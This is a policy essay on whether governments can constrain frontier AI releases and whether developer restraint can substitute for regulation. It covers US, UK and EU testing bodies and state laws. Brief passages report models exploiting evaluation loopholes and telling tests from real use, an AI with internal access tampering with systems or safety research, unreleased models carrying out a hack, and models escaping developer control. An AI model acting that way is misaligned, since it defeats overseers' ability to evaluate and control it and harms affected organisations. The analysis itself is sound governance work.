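# Government capacity to constrain frontier AI deployment, and developers' release decisions as a substitute for public regulation

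## What is being decided when a frontier model is released?

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Anthropic kept it off general sale and gave it to a limited group of companies and software maintainers so they could repair the flaws first. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that month that no regulator could have required Anthropic to restrict access, and no government could have prevented a general release.

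A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build such models. Each company's release decision covers whether to make a model available to outsiders, when, to whom and with which safeguards. How far governments can constrain these decisions, and whether a company's own caution can substitute for public regulation, are open questions.

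### The stages of deployment

Somebody can hold a model back at any of six stages: training, internal use, testing, restricted release, general release and publication of its weights (the numbers it learns in training, which let anyone who has them run it). Testing begins during training and overlaps with internal use, and many models' weights are never published.

The developer controls the training stage. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In November it moved the start of pretraining, the first phase of training, for its next model to January (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause is easy to reverse because the run can resume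 and the model has not left the company, unless somebody has stolen the weights. American public authorities have had little control over training. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, but the Trump administration rescinded it. Just Security proposes that governments license runs above a set amount of computing power, which is feasible because only a handful of firms make the specialised chips.

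Internal use comes next and can last for months. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, defines it as a provider making a model available for use within the provider itself, temporarily or permanently. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The first internal version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview dates from 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card (the developer's published account of its tests and risks). Before releasing that version internally, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems, which it had never done for an earlier model. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how an AI model with wide access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research.

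Harm from internal use can also reach outsiders. Mills (2026) recalls in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that unreleased models carried out the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer can switch off an internal model, but this does not undo a break-in. The same is true of Control Room, a system that OpenAI has built to halt the computing jobs its models run, according to Inc. Russia.

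Little law covers this stage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their frontier models. Pistillo considers it unsettled whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use at all. The gap could soon matter more, because Mills's sources, more than two dozen unnamed people, describe a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did so, regulators would have no release decision to review. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills.

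Testing provides the evidence for the other decisions, and it has become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic acknowledges that late in its evaluations it found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and that its judgements increasingly rest on subjective impressions.

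Outside testers, including government bodies, were able to examine Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it to them. According to Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, the US government was close to a voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release in July 2026, but the review process, the definition of a frontier model and even whether the scheme would be voluntary were still uncertain. Unless a tester has legal power over the release, the developer decides what to do after seeing the test results.

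Developers restrict a release either by giving the model only to selected users or by blocking some capabilities in the public version. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners for Mythos Preview, and says that more than 40 further organisations received access. In June Anthropic did both. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a public model, Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, and Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google also restricted a release in September, withholding its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

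A developer that hosts its model keeps a good deal of control after release. It can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). This control is imperfect even when only a few users are given access. Within weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, Just Security noted reports that unauthorised users had gained access to the model.

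General release keeps the same controls but applies them to far more users. The company can shut down the service, but customers keep any attack code they have already obtained. Public law applies most clearly at this stage. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to mitigate systemic risks, although Just Security objects that neither the Act nor its guidance specifies how much mitigation is enough. State laws in California and New York require frontier developers to disclose information but do not give any regulator the power to halt a deployment.

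Publishing a model's weights is the one stage of release that nobody can reverse. Once a developer does this, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025, the host loses all its controls over every downloaded copy. Other people can retrain the model, remove its safety mechanisms and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge. A court or regulator could still punish the publisher, but its order would not reach the copies. Watermarks in the weights and methods for tracing a modified model back to its parent help a little, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that people can defeat both with some effort. The most important decision therefore comes before publication. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends widening access in steps, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and adjust its safeguards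 while they are still in place.

Outsiders see least of the early stages, when a mistake is easiest to correct. A government that wants to act before general release has to know about a model while, officially, only the company has it.

### Six parts of regulatory capacity

Regulatory capacity is a public body's ability to constrain conduct in practice, and passing a law provides only part of it. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that a statute can create a duty but leave its operation to later rules, and that mandates and budgets determine whether an institution can carry out a commitment. Their method grades what governments have put in writing and does not estimate how well it is enforced. For frontier models, it helps to divide regulatory capacity into six components.

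- Legal authority is the power to order something, such as the handover of a document or a halt to a release. Several bills in the US Congress would create ways to suspend dangerous systems, but none had become law when Tam, in *United States*, surveyed the field in November 2026.
- Information means knowing what a model can do and what its developer plans to do with it. The developer always has this first.
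- Expertise is the ability to judge that information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) separates the knowledge needed to talk credibly with developers from the knowledge needed to build a system, and argues that AI governance relies on the ability to talk, which runs out as systems become more opaque. Recruitment is part of the trouble. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) blames fixed government pay scales and slow hiring, though it does not regard the shortage of experts as a problem for governments alone.
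- Speed is the ability to act while the decision is still open. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* offers a measure: OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and California did not pass SB 53, a fairly light transparency law, until September 2025. Anthropic went from first internal use of Mythos Preview to a public model of the same class in fifteen weeks. Knowledge goes stale at that pace too, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns.
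- Enforcement is whatever makes an order costly to ignore: inspectors, fines, courts. The EU's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the machinery for enforcing them started a year later.
- Independence is the ability to decide against the companies on whose cooperation the regulator depends. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) calls capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, a particular concern for AI, since regulated firms are often best placed to produce the technical expertise that regulators need.

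A government can have one of these and lack another. Basel II, an international set of capital rules for banks, required large banks to disclose the internal models they used to calculate their risks. Supervisors had the authority to ask for this information and received it. But according to *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), they lacked the technical capacity to tell whether the models did what the banks claimed, and the consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis had other causes too, so the case is weak evidence of how much damage the missing expertise did, but it does show that supervisors can receive information without being able to evaluate it. Britain has the reverse problem with AI. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models but has no direct regulatory powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that a coherent regime would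 need new powers, resources and a statutory footing for regulators and the institutions that support them.

### Self-restraint, de facto regulation and delegation

People often say that AI companies "regulate themselves", and the phrase runs together three quite different relations between a company and the public.

Self-restraint means that a company limits its own product or conduct. Examples include Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining and its new rule that staff wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. The company bears most of the direct burden and can reverse its decision. If it wrote the limit down and applied it consistently, this would amount to self-regulation, in which companies write, apply and enforce their own rules.

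De facto regulation occurs when a private body's decisions constrain other people as a regulator's would, even though no law gives it that role. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* recounts how Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand in February 2026 to use its Claude models for "all lawful uses". The refusal restricted the Pentagon's use of Claude more tightly than the law did. However, the Pentagon could look for another supplier, and a seller's terms don't constrain a customer who can easily switch. The term "de facto regulation" therefore fits better when customers have fewer alternatives, and at the frontier they may have none for a while.

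Delegation requires a public authority to give a private body some of its own power. Illinois comes close to this with a law that requires frontier developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028, so private inspectors will do part of the checking. When the authority must also approve or oversee the private body's work, and can overrule it, the arrangement is supervised self-regulation.

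The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies had signed by the end of September 2026, is self-regulation monitored by a government, not delegation. At a meeting in December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee that would review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The government asked for these controls and helped set the dates, but the accord is voluntary, so it gave the companies no public power and no enforceable duties.

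One decision can fall under two of these headings. Keeping Mythos Preview off the market was self-restraint, but choosing which organisations could use it to find flaws in their own software was closer to de facto regulation, because it determined whose software was protected early. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* describes how authority can move to private actors "by default, not by democratic choice" when governments cannot deploy digital systems themselves. That description fits the Glasswing list fairly well, since the company that had the model ranked the world's software by importance without anyone delegating that job to it.

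### Substitutes, complements and the right to decide

A private decision substitutes for public regulation when it achieves what a public rule would have achieved in the same case, so that the rule adds little. The two are complements when each makes the other work better. For example, a developer's test results can give a regulator information it could not produce alone, and a rule that binds every developer puts a cautious one at less of a disadvantage if it waits.

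A developer's restraint substitutes for regulation to the extent that it achieves what a law would have achieved. Suppose a law in April 2026 had required developers to keep any model with Mythos Preview's hacking abilities from the general public. Anthropic would have done much the same as it did, but the law would have made a large difference for a rival that had a similar model and was less willing to withhold it. Anthropic says in the system card that its decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The restraint was therefore a judgement about one model, and no written rule, public or private, committed the company to repeat it. Whether restraint can replace regulation beyond a single case depends on conditions such as how rivals behave and how soon somebody publishes an equivalent model.

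The companies mostly talk as if their restraint were a complement to public regulation. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules and cited their own pauses in doing so (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). This is some evidence that they do not think their own caution is enough, but they also have an interest in a common rule because it would hold back competitors who have not paused.

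All of this concerns results, which do not settle whether the decider had the right to decide. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind or affect others, as distinct from making them well. A legislature may have every right to act and still ban a harmless model, and a company may withhold a dangerous model without any public mandate. Just Security describes Anthropic's choices as reasonable but still finds the situation alarming, because "relief is not the same as security".

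A fair reply is that nobody ordinarily needs a mandate to refrain from selling something, and if Anthropic had shelved the model, it would be odd to ask what gave it the right. This reply is strong for pure self-restraint but weakens as the effects on outsiders grow. Selling a model can endanger people who never bought it or agreed to its terms, such as the patients of a hospital whose computers an attacker shuts down. On this view, releasing a model needs more justification than withholding it, and giving protection to a chosen list falls somewhere in between.

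Accountability is a separate requirement, a duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Anthropic explained its decision at length in a public document that anyone could criticise. But publication gave readers no power to reverse the decision or penalise the company, so the explanation met only part of this definition.

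## Do regulators have the staff, money and access to judge a model?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, is the main American body for testing frontier models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. Congress has given it $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million government loan spread over two years brings its funding for 2026 to about $15 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the funding of the British testing body, UK AISI, at almost six times that total, and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Both comparisons imply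 that UK AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, had 125 staff in late 2025 against a goal of 140, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). The number who can judge a frontier model is smaller, because only two of the Office's six units, those for compliance and safety, deal with enforcement. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 full-time staff in the safety unit alone.

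California's SB 53 divides oversight between two existing offices. Developers report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, for up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require either office to test a model.

| Body | Money and staff | Access to models | Power over a release | What the public sees |
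|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million a year plus a loan; under a third of UK AISI's staff | Developers grant it voluntarily | None | No model assessments since June 2026 |
| UK AISI | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Developers grant it voluntarily | None directly | Its own research, and flaws that developers credit to it |
| EU AI Office | 125 staff in late 2025 | Can demand documents and investigate | Can restrict a model or fine its provider | Little; developers' reports go to the Office |
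| California's two offices | No testing staff under SB 53 | None; developers send reports | Fines, but no power to halt | A yearly anonymised summary of incidents from 2027 |

### CAISI in 2026

The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has never formally authorised it, so no statute protects it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. At a House hearing in January, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that Congress should make the centre permanent but wanted it to concentrate on technical standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

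In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with that company, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Chris Fall, who had worked at the Department of Energy during President Trump's first term, replaced him the same month. In May White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

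In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented a new executive order on AI security. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over evaluation, and complained that the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The halt was meant to be temporary, but CAISI was still not publishing its assessments in November.

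Fall resigned after three months as director, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also became CAISI's acting director. In August, members of Congress started asking why the reports had stopped.

By October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes this to the news site The Information, whose White House source blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report, based on two unnamed former officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.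 Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings the industry dislikes, while defenders think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The defenders have a point, since UK AISI also has close ties to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But UK AISI publishes research. When a testing body reports to political staff and publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether officials ignored an unwelcome finding, softened it or never received one.

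### What H.R. 9363 would change

U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), on 18 June with co-sponsors from both parties. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), drafted three days before the vote, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay scales and pay them up to the Vice President's salary. Its director would have a seat in any White House process on AI policy and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. Those provisions address the centre's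 position in 2026, when it tested models but had little part in the decisions about them.

The same text keeps the centre weak in other ways. Testing would remain voluntary, the director would have no regulatory or enforcement authority, and the whole section would expire after five years. It also forbids any federal, state or local government to regulate a developer's related activity using information the developer gave the centre. Developers would probably share more on those terms, because disclosure could not lead to a penalty. But the best-informed technical body in the government could not give that information to a regulator with the power to act on it.

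Transformer argues that a statute would help insulate CAISI from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of. The second claim is stronger, because under the committee's text an administration could not simply abolish the centre. But the director would have no fixed term and could decide whether to publish an evaluation, so a White House could still keep evaluations from being published by replacing the director. Most of what happened to CAISI in 2026 would have been possible under H.R. 9363.

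Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thinks $20 million is too little. He told Kratsios at a hearing in July that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". His earlier and much broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have authorised that amount a year for three years. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that stops a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. FedScoop reports that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million in committee but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. The larger figure is therefore an informed guess, and he has not published a costed plan to support it.

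*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that H.R. 9363 had not reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte said that day that Congress could combine it with related bills for a vote in December. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when a new Congress meets in January. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the Science Committee, has said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, so a new version of the bill might include more money.

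Even if the bill became law, it would only authorize the spending; Congress supplies the money through separate appropriations acts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a committee draft on 12 November. Existing federal funding runs out after 11 December, and negotiators were discussing a stopgap into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). A stopgap usually holds agencies at roughly the previous year's level, so CAISI will probably operate on about $10 million a year through the winter even if H.R. 9363 passes.

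### Why expertise is hard to hire

Pay is the plainest obstacle. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base salaries for senior technical staff, converted to dollars:

| Employer | Base salary |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AISI | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

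The company figures come from salary websites and leave out shares, which can be worth a great deal. Commission staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, which probably narrows the gap in take-home pay but does not come close to closing it. UK AISI, also a public employer, pays far more than the EU AI Office, though still less than the companies.

Slow recruitment, internal paperwork and pressure to balance staff nationalities have made it harder for the EU AI Office to fill posts, including senior ones, and a larger salary budget would not fix these problems. National governments are also recruiting from the same small pool to enforce the AI Act at home. Germany's draft law provides for 100 full-time staff at its national body, although their duties would be wider than judging frontier models.

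Some people do take the pay cut. Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, is head of AI safety at CAISI, and Transformer describes the centre's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. Kratsios wants to attract others for "tours of duty", short spells in government between private jobs. These limit the pay cut to a few years, but they may also weaken the regulator's independence, since someone who expects to return to a laboratory has a reason not to offend it.

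The knowledge is also concentrated in the companies because their staff work on the newest models every day. A government that refuses to hire from them will have fewer people with current knowledge. Burns's four days as director probably made recruitment harder, because a researcher thinking of leaving a laboratory for CAISI now has to consider that the White House may hold their former employer against them.

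### Access at the developer's discretion

Experts also need access to the model, but CAISI and UK AISI have no power to demand it, so the developer can decide which version they see, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. The executive order of 2 June 2026 did not change this, because its framework for reviewing models for up to 30 days before release is voluntary, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

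The depth of a tester's access matters as much as its length. A tester who can only type questions into a model sees its answers, but one with access to the weights can also study its internal workings or retrain it to find out how easily somebody could remove its safeguards. Developers have reason to be careful about sharing weights, since a leak from the tester could expose the model. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that relying on commercial cloud providers for such tests could be a security problem, and they find that the EU AI Office has no clear plan for obtaining the computing power it needs. UK AISI has priority access to national supercomputers.

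The EU AI Office can legally require information from developers, but it may still receive it late. Under the code of practice, a developer has to submit a report on a model's tests and safeguards by the time the model goes on the market. A signatory acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer, so the Office may receive the full report after the public has started using the model.

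UK AISI and CAISI depend on companies' goodwill for access, so a company they embarrassed badly enough could offer less next time. This does not prove that they go easy on anyone. In June, OpenAI called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI may value competent testing, and it may also prefer a civilian body with no power over releases to the security officials who were then gaining influence and might slow a release down. Both motives could easily be at work.

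### Tests that wear out and models that change

A test stops being informative when models pass nearly all of it. If two successive models solve 98 and 99 of a regulator's 100 hacking exercises, the regulator cannot tell from the scores whether the newer model is slightly better or vastly more dangerous. With each generation of models, a testing body has to pay people to write harder exercises, check that they work and keep them secret so that developers do not train on them.

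Testing also costs more than it once did. In March 2026 UK AISI published research, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, showing that models succeed at more hacking tasks when testers give them a larger computing budget for each attempt. A tester who stops early will therefore underestimate what the model can do. This is a serious problem for a regulator with little money, because a better-funded attacker could get more out of the model than the official assessment suggested.

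Even a good result goes out of date when developers update a model after release, loosen or tighten its safeguards, or connect it to new tools. Gardhouse and colleagues stress this point for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, because the danger depends on which tools an agent can reach and what permissions its user has given it. An agent that can only read a company's files poses a different risk from one that can also send money, even if both use the same model. A regulator who tested the model before release may never have seen the combination of tools and permissions that causes harm.

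Retesting a model after every update would overwhelm any of these bodies, but the first test becomes less relevant as the model changes. A sensible rule would require a new review only after a substantial change. But judging whether a change is substantial takes much the same expertise and access as the review, and if the regulator lacks them, the developer will in practice make that judgement too.

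### A regulator's budget beside a laboratory's

CAISI's $10 million annual appropriation would pay for roughly 24 to 41 senior technical people at the company salaries in the table above, or fewer than 14 at the rate of the best-paid roles, with nothing left for computers, offices or other staff. The leading laboratories each spend well over $1 billion a year, much of it on computing. A company spending $1 billion a year would spend the equivalent of CAISI's appropriation in less than four days.

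This comparison shows who can outbid the other for staff and who can afford to repeat an expensive test a thousand times. CAISI cannot check everything a laboratory does, and $100 million would not change that.

It shows much less about whether CAISI can judge a particular model, because laboratories spend most of their money on building models and serving customers, which a tester does not have to do. METR has only about 30 staff and concentrates on what frontier models can do as agents, which is one of the hardest parts of the subject. Gardhouse and colleagues take METR's size as a warning for the EU AI Office, because if one kind of risk takes 30 people, covering all of them would take many more. METR's size can also be read more hopefully, since a few dozen specialists cost little by the standards of a national government, and UK AISI's budget would cover several teams that size. The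 useful benchmark for a regulator is therefore the cost of the tests it needs to run, which nobody in this debate has set out in detail.

### What a small expert body can do

UK AISI is the best evidence that a modest body can improve a release. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. These were serious enough for the developers to disclose. Developers don't always need a law to make them act on such findings, because none of them wants a customer or a criminal to find the flaw first.

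Neither document credits CAISI with finding a flaw. The gap is consistent with the difference in money and staff, but it is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because the companies choose what to put in these documents and CAISI's findings may be classified or have gone to the developers privately. Outsiders cannot check because of the halt on publication.

UK AISI is also limited because it can only advise developers. That is less of a problem when a developer is happy to repair a flaw than when a finding calls for months of delay, or for keeping a profitable model off the market, because the developer's and tester's interests then diverge. UK AISI gives its advice more weight by working with other parts of government, such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and by feeding its findings to regulators, but none of them can order a developer to hold back a frontier model on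 UK AISI's word.

### Would more money help without authority?

Giving CAISI more money to improve its tests is worthwhile, because better tests would find more flaws that developers want to fix. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do something similar to its present work, "a little bit better, and a little bit more". The money would not make officials take the results into account. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government imposed export controls on them in June, and its results seem to have had little influence on that decision. Officials with access to the president made the decision among themselves, and a larger laboratory at NIST would not have given CAISI a say in it.

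An advisory body can still have influence by publishing. A public finding that a model is dangerous puts pressure on the developer, informs customers and gives legislators something to cite, so the June halt probably reduced CAISI's influence more than its small budget did. Congress would do more to constrain developers by protecting the centre's right to publish than by giving it another $10 million, and protecting that right would cost almost nothing. A detailed report on how a model helps with hacking can teach hackers, but a testing body can publish its conclusions and withhold the method.

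Legal authority would affect what regulators can do with their funding more than anything else. A bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced on 10 November would require developers to submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, and they would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations in order to deploy them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day review that could be extended by another 30 days. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

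Under such a rule, an agency with too few experts would either let models through unexamined when the deadline passed or sign off on reviews it had not done properly. Gottheimer also argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, so the agency could not simply contract the work out. Congress would have to fund the experts before the first deadline, and the EU AI Office has found that hiring them can take much longer than 60 days.

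## Can legislatures pass rules that bind a release?

Four major laws cover frontier models now or will from January 2027. Only one, the European Union's AI Act, lets a public authority keep a model off the market because of the danger it poses. The other three, in California, New York and Illinois, require developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents, but developers still decide whether to release a model.

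| Law | Who has the full set of duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Power to stop a dangerous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation | Attorney general | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Attorney general, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
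| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Same as California | 72 hours | Same as New York | Attorney general, with the state's emergency management agency | None |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | Yes |

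An operation here is a single calculation during training, and the total roughly measures a model's scale. The European threshold is one-tenth of the American one.

The three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because frontier developers will operate in all of them.

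The fines in the three laws apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. A young company below it that used investors' money to train a frontier model would still have to publish a basic report at release and disclose serious incidents, but none of the laws sets a civil penalty for failing to do so.

### How "trust but verify" works in California

California's legislators first tried to restrict releases directly. SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An expert group formed after the veto produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which took "trust but verify" as its guiding idea. SB 53 followed in September 2025, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it a pared-down successor to the vetoed bill.

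The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) relies on companies to write the rules. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it reviews those safeguards before a release or extensive internal use, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The company decides what its framework says on each subject, so two developers could set very different thresholds for hacking ability and both comply.

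Publication gives these promises legal force. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that conceals a serious incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators by the day they release a new model. On a plain reading, this duty covers a restricted release such as Mythos Preview's, because "deploy" includes giving a model to any third party for use, unless the main purpose is evaluation.

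Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release a model that can attack power grids until an outside team has tried and failed to break the model's safeguards. The company finishes such a model just as a rival is about to launch one. If the company releases the model without the test, it breaks the law. But it could amend the framework first, and would then have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law's text does not require the state to approve the amendment or the company to wait before releasing the model.

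SB 53 therefore holds a developer to whatever promise it has not yet withdrawn. This still puts some pressure on the company, because it has to explain publicly why it withdrew a promise and cannot lawfully lie about it. The fine adds less pressure, because $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it. The text leaves unclear whether a forbidden release that lasts for months counts as one violation or many.

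SB 53 is weaker on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group advocates stronger rules, but the statute largely supports its objection. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to test a model or inspect a company. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish if they keep the full version for five years.

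SB 53 does more for whistleblowers. Employees who work on the risk of serious incidents can take their concerns to the attorney general, and a company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who raises a concern, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order a company to stop such retaliation, which is the only kind of injunction SB 53 itself provides for.

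California's unfair-competition law may offer another route to a court order. It lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, and SB 53 leaves the state's other laws intact. A release that broke the developer's own framework might qualify as one, but it is unclear whether a judge would halt a model on that ground.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while the risks are uncertain, since a premature rule could entrench a bad policy and a late one could leave people exposed. Much depends on choices California makes now, and they single out three: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents.

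Coverage is hard to adjust because the thresholds are in the statute. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general revise the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Under the final version, the Department of Technology sends the legislature recommendations each year from 2027, and legislators have to pass any change. If better methods let a company reach the frontier with fewer training operations, its model could fall outside the law until legislators amend it.

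The more detailed a framework is, the more of it can be enforced. A court can tell whether a company ran a named test before release, but it would struggle to find that the company broke a promise to take "appropriate" precautions. New York's law is slightly stricter on this point because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

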